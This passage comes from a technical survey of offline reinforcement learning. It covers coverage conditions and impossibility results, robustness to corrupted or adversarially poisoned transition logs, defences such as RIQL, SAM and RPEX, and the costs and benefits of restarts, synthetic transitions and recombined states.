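Three other conditions control the estimation error. The first is Bellman completeness, and the second is a class that contains the best policy's occupancy ratio. The third is low Bellman rank, which means that a candidate's average Bellman error under a policy is determined by a few numbers describing that policy. This third condition also comes with unusual requirements for the log. The log must contain pairs of independent transitions from each of many policies, and those policies must together cover the numbers that describe the best one. Liu, Snyder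 and Wei prove that learning can become impossible if either requirement isn't met.

Any condition from the first group works with any condition from the second, which gives nine combinations. Earlier research had covered only two of them. The algorithm is hard to run because it has to solve a game over policies and environments. Also, nobody has shown that the decision complexity is the smallest possible measure.

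The two impossibility examples show failures on opposite sides of this division. In the hidden-set example, the first actions differ in value by 1.01, so the learner could choose easily if it could estimate their values, but unreachable records prevent it from doing so. In the four-family example, the learner's estimates are accurate, but it can't choose safely.

The table compares the main results. "Possible" means that the required amount of data doesn't depend on the number of states, except through the size of the function classes.

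| What the function classes can represent | Coverage | Data format | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every policy's value function | Full | Separate transitions | Impossible in general (Foster and colleagues) |
| $Q^{\star}$, with Bellman completeness | Full | Separate transitions | Possible with fitted Q-iteration (Chen and Jiang) |
| $Q^{\star}$ | Pushforward | Separate transitions | Possible with BVFT (Xie and Jiang) |
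| $Q^{\star}$, in a deterministic environment | Full | Separate transitions | Possible by minimizing squared error (Chen and Jiang) |
| The penalized value function and its occupancy ratio | Partial | Separate transitions | Possible with PRO-RL (Zhan and colleagues) |
| $Q^{\star}$, with Bellman completeness | Partial | Separate transitions or complete trajectories | Impossible in general (Liu, Snyder and Wei) |
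| $Q^{\star}$, with Bellman completeness and a value gap or regularization | Partial | Separate transitions | Possible (Liu, Snyder and Wei) |
| Every policy's value function, linear in known features | Full | Complete trajectories from one policy | Possible (Tkachuk and colleagues) |

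## What if a fault or an attacker writes false transitions into the data?

The guarantees discussed so far assume that every record is true. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that assumption and borrowed a contamination model from robust statistics. In this model, an adversary inspects $N$ genuine transitions and replaces up to $\varepsilon N$ of them with any records it chooses. The learner sees only the altered dataset. In a log of a million transitions with $\varepsilon$ = 1%, the adversary can replace up to 10,000 records.

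A random fault is a weaker threat than the adversary because it isn't targeted. A guarantee against the adversary therefore also covers any fault that affects no more than the same share of the log.

Later work applies the same corruption model to other kinds of data. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), for example, each record consists of two trajectories and a label for the one a person preferred, and the attacker may alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these records.

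### Damage that more data cannot repair

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a task with $H$ steps and $d$ features, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of $dH\varepsilon$, so some of the damage can remain no matter how much data is logged.

The simplest case is a table, where $d$ is the number of state-action pairs. With 200 pairs, at least one pair makes up no more than 0.5% of the log. An adversary who may alter 0.1% of the log can make all of those changes to that pair's records and alter a fifth of them. If each reward is 0 or 1, this moves the pair's average reward by up to 0.2.

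Suppose this pair has an average reward of 0.6 in the log, and a rival pair has 0.5. Either the log is accurate, or the pair's true average is 0.4 and the adversary changed a fifth of its rewards from 0 to 1. Both explanations fit the log equally well. Whichever one the learner assumes, it loses 0.1 per step if the other is true, even with a log ten times as long.

The adversary in this argument alters only rewards. Letting the learner decide in advance how to collect the data wouldn't help, because some state-action pair always makes up only a small share of the data. Once $d$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$, the adversary can rewrite every record of the rarest pair.

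This differs from ordinary robust statistics, where the error of the best estimators of an average doesn't grow with the dimension of the data. A reinforcement learner has to estimate many separate averages from one log, and the adversary needs to corrupt only one of them.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a similar example using a tree. At each level, every action leads to a random branch, so no policy can steer towards a particular leaf and collect much data there. The adversary can therefore erase every positive reward at that leaf without exceeding its corruption limit.

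### What coverage the guarantees need

For their positive results, Zhang and colleagues assume a linear Markov decision process with known features, which guarantees Bellman completeness. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, as fitted Q-iteration does, but replaces ordinary regression with a method that tolerates some false data.

Under full coverage, the error that remains with unlimited data is proportional to $\varepsilon/\xi$, where $\xi$ measures how much the log varies in the feature direction it covers worst. The algorithm doesn't need $\varepsilon$ as an input, but the guarantee is vacuous if $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\xi$, because the adversary could then control all the data in that direction.

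Under partial coverage, the algorithm also subtracts a penalty, and the remaining error grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Reducing the share of false transitions from 1% to 0.25% therefore only halves the bound on that error. Setting the penalty requires knowing $\varepsilon$ or a good upper limit on it.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this knowledge is necessary, using a choice between two actions. Suppose a log has 10,000 records. The first action appears in 100 of them and always gives a reward of 1. The second appears in the other 9,900 and gives an average reward of 0.5. If nobody altered the log, the first action is better. If somebody altered 1% of the log, all 100 records of the first action could be false, and its true reward could always be 0.

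An algorithm that learns the best action from accurate logs has to choose the first action here, and it loses 0.5 if the log is false. Partial coverage holds in both cases, because the log contains whichever action is better. An online learner could tell which case it is in by trying the first action a few times.

*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) extended this theory to logs with fewer episodes than features. It assumes that only $s$ of the $d$ features matter, though the learner doesn't know which ones, and that an adversary alters a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes.

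In this setting, the usual penalty has to be large enough at every state to account for any small set of features that might matter, which can make it so large that the guarantee becomes vacuous. Tran and colleagues instead fix a policy and lower only its estimated value at the start of the episode. They then improve the policy and repeat.

The table compares the errors that remain with unlimited data, on Tran and colleagues' common scale. The last column assumes 10,000 features, five of which matter, and 1% false data. It omits the coverage factors and a factor of $H^3$ that all five bounds share. In the coverage factors, $\kappa$ plays the role of concentrability for one good policy.

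| Result | Coverage | Remaining error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full | $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon/\xi$ | 1.0 |
| Tran and colleagues | Full | $s\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\xi$ | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Partial | $\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}$ | 10 |
| Tran and colleagues, slow regression | Partial | $\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$ | 0.22 |
| Tran and colleagues, fast regression | Partial | $\sqrt{s\kappa}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.71 |

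Sparsity helps most under partial coverage. Under full coverage, the sparse bound is smaller in this example only if fewer than ten features matter. Even the version with fast regression isn't practical, because another step has to search over small sets of features.

The bounds are also very loose. In an episode of ten steps, $H^3$ is 1,000, although the return can't exceed 10. If we ignore constants and take $\kappa=1$, the best partial-coverage bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if no more than one episode in five million is false. The real damage may be much smaller, but these theorems don't guarantee that.

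### Which part of the record is false

The theory lets the adversary alter a whole record. The experiments usually alter one element at a time, and the effects differ:

- **A false reward** changes one number in the bootstrapping target. The value of the next state stays as it was.
- **A false action** credits one action with the consequences of another. The state that follows is still a real one.
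- **A false starting state** attaches a real outcome to a state that may not exist. It can affect the values of real states only through shared parameters.
- **A false next state** makes the value of a real state-action pair depend on a state that may be impossible to reach.

The last case is the closest to the unreachable data of the impossibility theorems, and it is the false arrival from the A-B-U example.

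Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared the four cases in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They used D4RL's "medium-replay" logs of HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, which record what each robot did while it was still learning. They altered one element in 30% of the records. For the random version, they added noise of up to one standard deviation to each number. For the adversarial version, they reversed the sign of rewards and, for the other elements, chose noise to lower a trained value function's estimates. They tested every learned policy in the unaltered environment.

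The table gives scores averaged over the three robots. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions. EDAC takes pessimistic estimates from an ensemble of Q-functions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values using only logged actions, then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the better ones. RIQL is the defence that Yang and colleagues built on IQL.

| Altered element | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
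| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |

False next states did the most harm to all three standard value-based methods. Under random noise, each scored below behaviour cloning, which doesn't estimate values or use the next state. False starting states were the second most harmful to CQL and IQL, and did almost as much harm to EDAC as false next states did.

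Despite its pessimism, EDAC's average score fell by 68.5% compared with clean data, while IQL's fell by 31.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to its last step, which is a form of imitation.

To find out why false next states are so harmful, they examined the distribution of the bootstrapping targets. False rewards hardly changed it, but false next states gave it heavy tails, with many more extreme targets. This may be because IQL trains its state values only on states where a record starts. An altered next state is not one of them, so its value is an extrapolation, much like the value of an edge-of-reach state.

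### How RIQL limits the damage

RIQL's most effective change was to the regression. An ordinary least-squares fit squares every error, so a few extreme targets can dominate it. RIQL uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but lets large ones count only in proportion to their size:

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta,\\ |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta.\end{cases}$$

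In the A-B-U example, one false "go" record in ten raised the least-squares estimate for "go" to 1.71, above the safe action's 1.5. The Huber loss with $\delta=1$ gives 1.01, so the agent correctly chooses the safe action.

But if one "go" in ten really did lead to U, the value of "go" would be 1.71, and the Huber loss would still give 1.01. This loss reduces the influence of rare, extreme outcomes whether they are false or true. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove for it assumes that the errors average out to zero, and an attacker's errors need not.

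RIQL also rescales the states and replaces IQL's usual pair of Q-functions with a larger ensemble. Taking the lower of two estimates helped against most kinds of corruption, because the estimates tend to disagree on altered records. When next states were false, however, taking the lower estimate kept lowering the values until they diverged. RIQL therefore uses a low quantile of the ensemble, which is less extreme than the minimum.

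Together, these changes raised the score under random next-state noise from 18.6 to 57.6. False starting states then became the hardest case for RIQL, at least under random noise.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for IQL, in which the part due to corruption is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

where $M$ measures coverage and $\zeta$ adds up the corruption over all records. This part vanishes with more data only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the log. A fault that always affects 30% of the records doesn't meet that condition, so the bound doesn't explain the scores in the table.

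The benchmark tests whether a learner tolerates false records, not whether those records can be detected. It alters the next state in one record but not the copy of that state at the start of the following record. If the records are still in order, comparing the two copies would expose nearly every alteration. The comparison would not detect an attacker who changed both copies.

### Defences that avoid or adjust the value estimates

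A method that never bootstraps can't pass a false value back to earlier states. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* with the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the preceding states and actions and the total reward still to come. They altered 30% of the states, actions or rewards, and cut most of the logs to a small fraction of the original episodes, as little as 1%.

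Over nine tasks and three kinds of random corruption, the unmodified Decision Transformer averaged 45.1, compared with 31.1 for behaviour cloning, 29.3 for RIQL, and 3.5 for a method that gives less weight to records with uncertain values. RIQL's advantage over imitation in the earlier experiments therefore depended on having plenty of data.

Xu and colleagues raised the Decision Transformer's score to 57.8 with three changes to training. The model hides random parts of its internal representation, gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly, and eventually replaces the worst outliers with its own predictions. The last two changes could also suppress correct but unusual actions.

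The study stores whole trajectories, so an altered state is both the end of one step and the start of the next. It therefore does not test false next states separately.

Another proposal, *ADG* (2025), repairs the log before training. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. These models normally need clean examples, but *ADG* has to train them on a partly corrupted log.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, changed only the optimizer, not the log or the loss function. They suspected that corrupted data leads training to solutions where a small change in the network's weights causes a large increase in error. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) avoids such solutions by first moving the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the error fastest. It then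 uses the gradient there to update the original weights.

They applied SAM only to the network that estimates state values, again with 30% corruption on the medium-replay logs of the same three robots. One test altered states, and the other altered states, actions and rewards in separately chosen subsets of the log. If each subset contains 30% of the log, about 66% of the records have at least one false element.

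| Method | Random: without SAM | Random: with SAM | Adversarial: without SAM | Adversarial: with SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 34.5 | 44.4 | 22.5 | 36.0 |
| RIQL | 34.0 | 39.5 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SAM improved IQL's score in all 12 comparisons. It lowered RIQL's score in four of the 12, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent. Each score is an average of only three runs, and nearly half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption comes from a single Hopper test with widely varying results. Xu and Chen also tuned SAM's step size for each robot. They did not test SAM on altered next states, the most damaging kind of corruption.

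### When the agent can collect more data

If the agent can go back to the environment after offline training, it can check some of what it learned, but its new records may be faulty too. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) altered 30% of the offline log, trained a policy, and then altered the data from online training with a probability of 50%. The environment behaved normally, and the corruption happened when the agent stored its experience.

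They found that corrupted data also makes the policy give too much probability to bad actions. This matters little in the usual offline test, where the agent always takes its most probable action, but it matters more online, where the agent explores by sampling from the policy.

Their method, RPEX, builds on an earlier one called policy expansion, which freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent usually picks the one with the higher estimated value. RPEX adds the term

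$$\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

within fixed limits. An action that looks worse than average gets a penalty, which is larger if the policy rarely chooses that action. For example, an action that is 2 below average gets a penalty of 4 if its probability is 0.5, but 200 if its probability is 0.01.

The next table gives average scores on the same three robots, starting from policies trained with RIQL.

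| Altered element | After offline training | RIQL continued online | Policy expansion | RPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

RPEX recovered a great deal when actions or rewards were false. With false next states, it ended only 1.6 points above RIQL with continued training, so most of the improvement came from the new data, not from RPEX. With false states, online training made every version worse on average, though RPEX prevented most of the loss.

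Some tests described as corruption don't necessarily involve false records. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones while collecting data for two robot tasks. If the robot carried out those random actions, the records are accurate and the test measures tolerance of poor behaviour. The paper's method performed best at every level in a cube task. In a maze task, an older method, ReBRAC, did better until the share of random actions reached 40%.

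### Small attacks on rare behaviour

The share of false records is a poor predictor of the damage they do. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who makes small changes to records of rare but important behaviour. The attacker aims to reduce coverage, so that the learner no longer has good examples of what to do in unusual situations.

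On tasks that included simulated driving and the three robots, changing 1% of the data reduced returns by 83% on average, and by 90% when the attacker knew more about how agents represent the data. Even against the less informed attacker, CQL lost between 86% and 88% of its return on the robots, compared with an average of 42% when Yang and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the records. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the theory, in which an adversary does most harm by concentrating on data that is already scarce.

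The attack also worked against behaviour cloning, so distorted value estimates can't be the whole explanation.

A standard anomaly detector was poor at detecting the changes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered records found, was 12.5%, compared with more than 87% on other kinds of data.

Zhou and colleagues suggest three defences but tested none of them: adding data where coverage is thin, checking whether whole sequences make sense, and making learners less sensitive to rare trajectories. The last two have a drawback, since a learner that discounts everything rare will discount the genuine records that the attacker wanted to remove. It would be safer to collect several independent examples of rare situations and to keep an untouched copy of the original log, so that later changes are easy to find.

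### Why wrong rewards can be harmless

In some logs, every reward can be wrong without doing much harm. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on logs with the true rewards and on copies with rewards that were all zero, random or reversed in sign. On several logs, the agents trained on wrong rewards did better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

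The explanation is pessimism combined with a bias in the data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that might take it outside the log. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so the log contains little about what happens after a fall. The learner can stay within the log for long only by remaining upright and hopping, so it learns to do this without any useful reward.

Li and colleagues describe the learner as maximizing the logged reward, whether or not that reward is correct, among policies that stay within the state-action pairs in the log. If all such policies are good, the reward has little effect on how well the learned policy performs.

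This tolerance of wrong rewards disappears when staying within the log doesn't indicate success. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy in the log. They also did worse on the medium-replay logs of Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many different ways to keep an episode going, so a more varied log can make wrong rewards more harmful.

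The theorem behind this result assumes that every recorded next state is correct. This assumption is essential because the learner uses the next states to work out which actions will keep it within the logged data.

Suppose a cleaning robot works upstairs, and its owner always stops it before it reaches the edge of the stairs. A pessimistic learner will avoid the edge even if every logged reward is zero, because the log has no records of what happens beyond it. If a fault then adds records in which the robot drives over the edge and arrives in the hall, the action is in the log and seems to lead somewhere familiar, so pessimism no longer rules it out.

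A false next state outside the log has the opposite effect. If the records falsely show a useful action leading to an unknown state, a pessimistic robot will needlessly avoid that action.

Li and colleagues also propose removing unsafe states from a log so that a pessimistic learner will behave safely. That wouldn't help the robot on the stairs, because the false records start on the landing and end in the hall. Both are safe places, so the filter would keep the records.

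## What does it cost to train only on policy-induced data?

To deal with spurious data, Che recommends training only on complete trajectories that a policy produced in the environment. Collecting data this way creates no unreachable records, so nobody has to identify them. But the rule excludes restarted simulations, generated transitions and recombined episodes, some of which help the learner. A log that follows the rule can also lack the data needed to learn a better policy.

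### Coverage from a single policy

Suppose the cleaning robot has to pass 20 doors to reach its reward. Each door has one button that opens it and another that shuts the robot in a cupboard until the episode ends. A robot that presses buttons at random gets through all 20 doors about once in a million episodes ($2^{20}$). With a simulator that can place the robot at any door, 40 records would be enough, one for each button.

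Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no choice of logging policy avoids this cost if someone has to fix the policy before seeing any data. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best return can take on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. If the log can contain any mix of state-action pairs, the required number of records grows only polynomially.

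Pressing buttons at random is the safest choice in the worst case. A robot that presses the left button 90% of the time may need on the order of $10^{20}$ episodes if every door opens with the right-hand button. A good logging policy doesn't help either, since Xiao and colleagues show that halving the gap between a near-optimal policy and the best one can take just as many episodes.

Covering a game such as Go through random play is impractical. The board has 361 points, so a random player makes any particular sequence of ten opening moves about once in $10^{25}$ games.

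Training only on policy-induced data takes a modest amount of data when a task has few steps or few states. A task with five doors, for example, takes about 32 episodes. Standard benchmarks are little help in estimating how much data is needed because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, the promising results nearly always come from logs of a noisy but near-optimal policy.

An agent that changes its policy while it collects data can also avoid needing an exponential amount of data by learning about one door at a time. The log still consists of real episodes, but the guarantee for complete trajectories assumes a single fixed policy.

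The comparison with arbitrary state-action pairs applies to the tabular setting, so it shows the benefit of choosing any pair to sample but not the harm that unreachable transitions can do when states share parameters.

### Restarting a simulator

A simulator with local access lets the learner return to any state it has already visited. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) explains that the learner can then focus on the most informative states. It cites Go-Explore, which used such restarts to get the best results of its time on several Atari games with hard-to-find rewards.

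If the learner begins at the deployment start, local restarts never produce an unreachable record, because the learner has reached every restart state by acting. Che's rule would still exclude the resulting log, because the restarts break up the episodes. Local restarts can also give too much weight to rarely visited states, which is weak over-coverage.

Restarts also provide a second sample from the same state, which an ordinary log lacks. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used this to prove a guarantee for value-based learning. The guarantee requires that the function class contain $Q^{\star}$ and that some data distribution exist that would cover all policies well, but it doesn't require Bellman completeness.

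Restarting from a fixed distribution is riskier, because that distribution can include unreachable states. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) gives an example with a long sequence of buttons. The learner has a set of candidate policies but no value functions, and must find the best policy in the set.

Pressing the correct buttons keeps the agent in "good" states and earns a reward of 1 at the end. A wrong button before the last step sends it to "bad" states, where the final reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are also unreachable "distractor" states, which behave like good states except that the last button has the opposite effect. Each state produces so many observations that the learner rarely sees the same one twice.

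A quarter of the restarts begin in good states, a quarter in distractors and half in bad states. The table shows the probability of a reward for restarts before the last step.

| Buttons pressed after the restart | From a good state | From a distractor | From a bad state | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All correct except the last | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
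| Any other sequence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every sequence gets the same average reward, so the restarts give almost no information. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the number of episodes the learner needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the concentrability coefficient is only 6. Without the distractors, the first row would average 2/3 and the second 1/3. The learner could then find the correct buttons by working backwards from the last one, so excluding unreachable starts would solve this example.

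Letting the learner return to the same state would also solve the problem. It could press the same button ten times from one state at the last step. A good state or a distractor would give the same reward every time, while a bad state would give ten identical rewards with probability only 1/512. The learner could sort the last states this way and then work backwards.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for environments with a small number of underlying states, each with its own set of observations. The algorithm restarts from a fixed distribution and also goes back to states it has already seen, using both to build a small model that predicts the return of every candidate policy. It then picks the best policy. The algorithm needs only polynomially many samples if the restart distribution has pushforward coverage.

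Unreachable starts can even provide missing information, such as the reward in Z in the hidden-set example.

The learner also has to know which states are worth querying. In another construction by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the learner may query any state, but bad observations vastly outnumber good ones. With 20 steps, a random guess finds a good one about once in a million attempts, so policy learning still takes exponentially many queries.

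### Prior data for an agent that can explore

An agent that can interact with its environment can also use data that would be nearly worthless offline. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave an online agent a log without rewards. The method estimates the missing rewards and adds a bonus for unfamiliar states, which encourages the agent to visit states that appear in the log. When the agent reaches one, it observes the real reward and the bonus shrinks.

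In one test, they took a log from a large AntMaze maze and removed every transition that moved up or right, towards the goal, so no combination of the remaining transitions led from the start to the goal. Their agent still learned the task, while an agent with the true reward labels but no bonus failed. When they instead removed all the data around the goal, their method failed until they also gave the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states it encountered online.

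The agent in these tests could walk to the places in the log, so they did not test unreachable data. A bonus on the shelf records might never shrink, since the robot can't get there to check. The bonus could then raise the values of real states through shared parameters, much like the hallucinated values in Borderworld.

### What synthetic transitions add

Che's rule excludes all generated data, but two methods from 2026 show that such data can help even without interaction.

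In *FaST*, Campa, Das and Das (2026) generate each transition in stages: state, action, next state, reward and end marker. They train policies on a million generated transitions and no real ones. In their best-of-10 version, the generator proposes ten actions for each state and keeps the one with the highest advantage, the estimated gain over the state's usual value. They compare this with generating five million transitions and keeping the 20% with the highest advantages.

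The table shows the average change in D4RL score relative to training on the real log, calculated from the reported scores. Each row covers three simulated robots and two learning algorithms, TD3+BC and IQL.

| Log | Generated data, no selection | Filter | Best-of-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | +0.5 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| Medium-replay | +0.6 | +3.9 | +11.3 |
| Medium-expert | +2.9 | −10.5 | −12.1 |

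On the first two kinds of log, best-of-10 beat the real data in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average gain of 8.9 points. Generated data without selection gained almost nothing on these logs, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing better actions.

On the medium-expert logs, selection often lowered scores sharply. With IQL, the Hopper score was 79.9 on real data, 101.5 on unselected generated data and 44.2 with best-of-10 selection. Campa and colleagues suspect that errors in the advantage estimates are the cause. These logs mix data from a mediocre policy and an expert one, and a value function fitted to both may assign higher values to the mediocre policy's actions in states that both visit. This explanation is plausible but untested, and selection slightly improved the Walker2d score on the same kind of log.

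The comparison between the filter and best-of-10 is also relevant to deleting data, because the filter discards states along with their poor actions, while best-of-10 keeps the distribution of states and replaces the actions. Across the 12 medium and medium-replay comparisons, the filter gained only about half as much as best-of-10. But the filter raised all six scores when Campa and colleagues applied it to data from another generator, SynthER, so discarding states isn't always harmful. Neither method selects for accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show how many generated transitions were false.

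Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, make smaller changes to real records. Their method, BADA, moves a transition part of the way towards a neighbouring one:

$$s^{*}=s+\alpha(\tilde{s}-s),$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the neighbouring state and $\alpha$ is at most 0.2. The action, reward and next state move by the same fraction. The neighbour is either the step before or after in the same episode, or the most similar state in the whole log. Half of each training batch is real and half is synthetic.

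They tested BADA with ANQ, a recent offline method, on a tenth of the usual data from 12 D4RL logs:

| Data added to the small log | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44.1 |
| Mixup: blends of two random transitions | 32.0 |
| K-Mixup: blends of ten random transitions | 36.2 |
| BADA, neighbour in time | 51.6 |
| BADA, most similar state | 51.7 |

ANQ scored 70.8 on the full logs, so BADA recovered a little over a quarter of the points lost by training on the smaller dataset. BADA lowered the score in only one of 24 comparisons with the unaugmented small logs, while random blending lowered it on average. Gao and colleagues checked blended transitions against the real simulator and found larger errors for random pairs than for neighbours.

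Blending two states can produce an invalid one, even when they are close together. For example, a point between two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall may lie inside the wall.

BADA adds little when data is plentiful. On the full logs, it raised ANQ's average from 70.8 to about 72. ANQ's total over six AntMaze logs was 394.5 without BADA and 391.4 or 394.6 with it.

BADA also made CQL less sensitive to false next states. Gao and colleagues added small random errors to the next state in 20% of the records for three robot kitchen tasks. CQL's average score fell from 26.6 to 19.5 without BADA, but only from 33.5 to 30.2 with BADA's most-similar-state version. Synthetic data that is slightly wrong can therefore reduce the harm from other errors in the log.

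### Recombining logged states

Many offline methods allow only actions that the log contains for a given state. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, relax this limit. Their learner may take an unlogged action if it leads to a logged state. It estimates the value of moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$Q(s,s') \leftarrow r(s,s')+\gamma\max_{s''}Q(s',s''),$$

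where $s''$ can be any logged state that a single action can reach from $s'$.

In one maze example, the log contains four short paths that together visit 57 states. A learner restricted to logged actions finds the goal from only 11 of those states, while the state-constrained learner finds it from all 57 because it can step from one path to a neighbouring one.

In the maze, the learner knows which squares are adjacent. For robots, Hepburn and colleagues train two models. An inverse model $I$ proposes an action that would lead from $s$ to $s'$, and a forward model $f$ predicts the result. Their algorithm, StaCQ, accepts the link if

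$$\big\|f(s,I(s,s'))-s'\big\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon,$$

which means that every coordinate of the prediction has to be within $\epsilon$ of the target.

StaCQ averaged 90.4 over nine D4RL locomotion logs, compared with 77.0 for IQL. On six AntMaze logs it averaged 51.6, below IQL's 63.0, and its standard deviation was more than 20 points on four of the six.

Hepburn and colleagues prove that the state-constrained policy is never worse than one restricted to logged actions. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and exact knowledge of which states are one action apart. If a learned model wrongly predicts that two states are one action apart, the error acts as a false transition.

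These results also qualify Che's statement that, without further interaction, no algorithm can outperform the behaviour in the data. Nobody can guarantee an improvement in general, but recombination often achieves one. On the Hopper medium log, for example, imitation scored 56.8 and StaCQ scored 101.8.

StaCQ uses "reachable" more narrowly than the rest of the literature on spurious data. It checks whether one logged state can follow another, not whether the agent can reach that state from its starting position, so two shelf states may pass the test. A forward search along these links could also identify unreachable records, but Hepburn and colleagues didn't test this.

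### Keeping doubtful data without trusting it

There are several options between Che's rule and training on everything. The evidence for them varies:

| Practice | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Keep episode order and start states | Proofs show the value of complete episodes under strong assumptions, but the practice has no direct test here |
| Tag the source of every record | Reasonable, but untested in the studies discussed here |
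| Give doubtful sources less weight | Untested for known sources of unreachable data |
| Train with and without the doubtful part | Tested on related problems, including Singh's unmarked joins, but not on unreachable records |

Keeping the records in order adds almost no overhead, and nobody can restore the order after shuffling them. A useful tag would identify the machine or simulator and record whether the run began at the deployment start, at a restart or in a generator. At one byte per record, the tag would add about a megabyte to a log of a million transitions.

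Tagging each record with its source can supply the information that the learner lacks in the impossibility theorem. Suppose that in the hidden-set example, the records from reachable states came from ordinary runs and the others from restarts. With these tags, the learner could set aside the restarts and usually choose correctly from about 50 of the remaining records.

Lower weights suit sources that may be partly useful. In the A-B-U example, one unreachable record among ten raised the shared value to 1.9 and made the agent choose the wrong action. With half the usual weight on the U record, the shared value is

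$$\frac{9\times1+0.5\times10}{9+0.5}=1.47,$$

and the agent chooses correctly. Any weight below 0.72 would do. But if U's reward were 100 instead of 10, the weight would have to be below about 0.06. A fixed discount for doubtful data therefore gives no general protection, and deletion is safer when someone knows that a source is both unreachable and misleading.

Training with and without the doubtful records measures their effect directly, but the learner's own value estimates can't be used to decide which policy is better. In the A-B-U example, training with the U records produces a policy with an estimated return of 1.71 and a real return of 0.9. Without those records, both returns are 1.5, so choosing the policy with the higher estimate would select the worse one.

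A few test runs would settle the matter. Where test runs are too dangerous, complete logged episodes can sometimes replace them. For example, every logged episode in which the agent chose "go" at A has a discounted return of 0.9. As the 20-step coin-flip example showed, this check works only for short tasks or for policies close to the one that generated the data.
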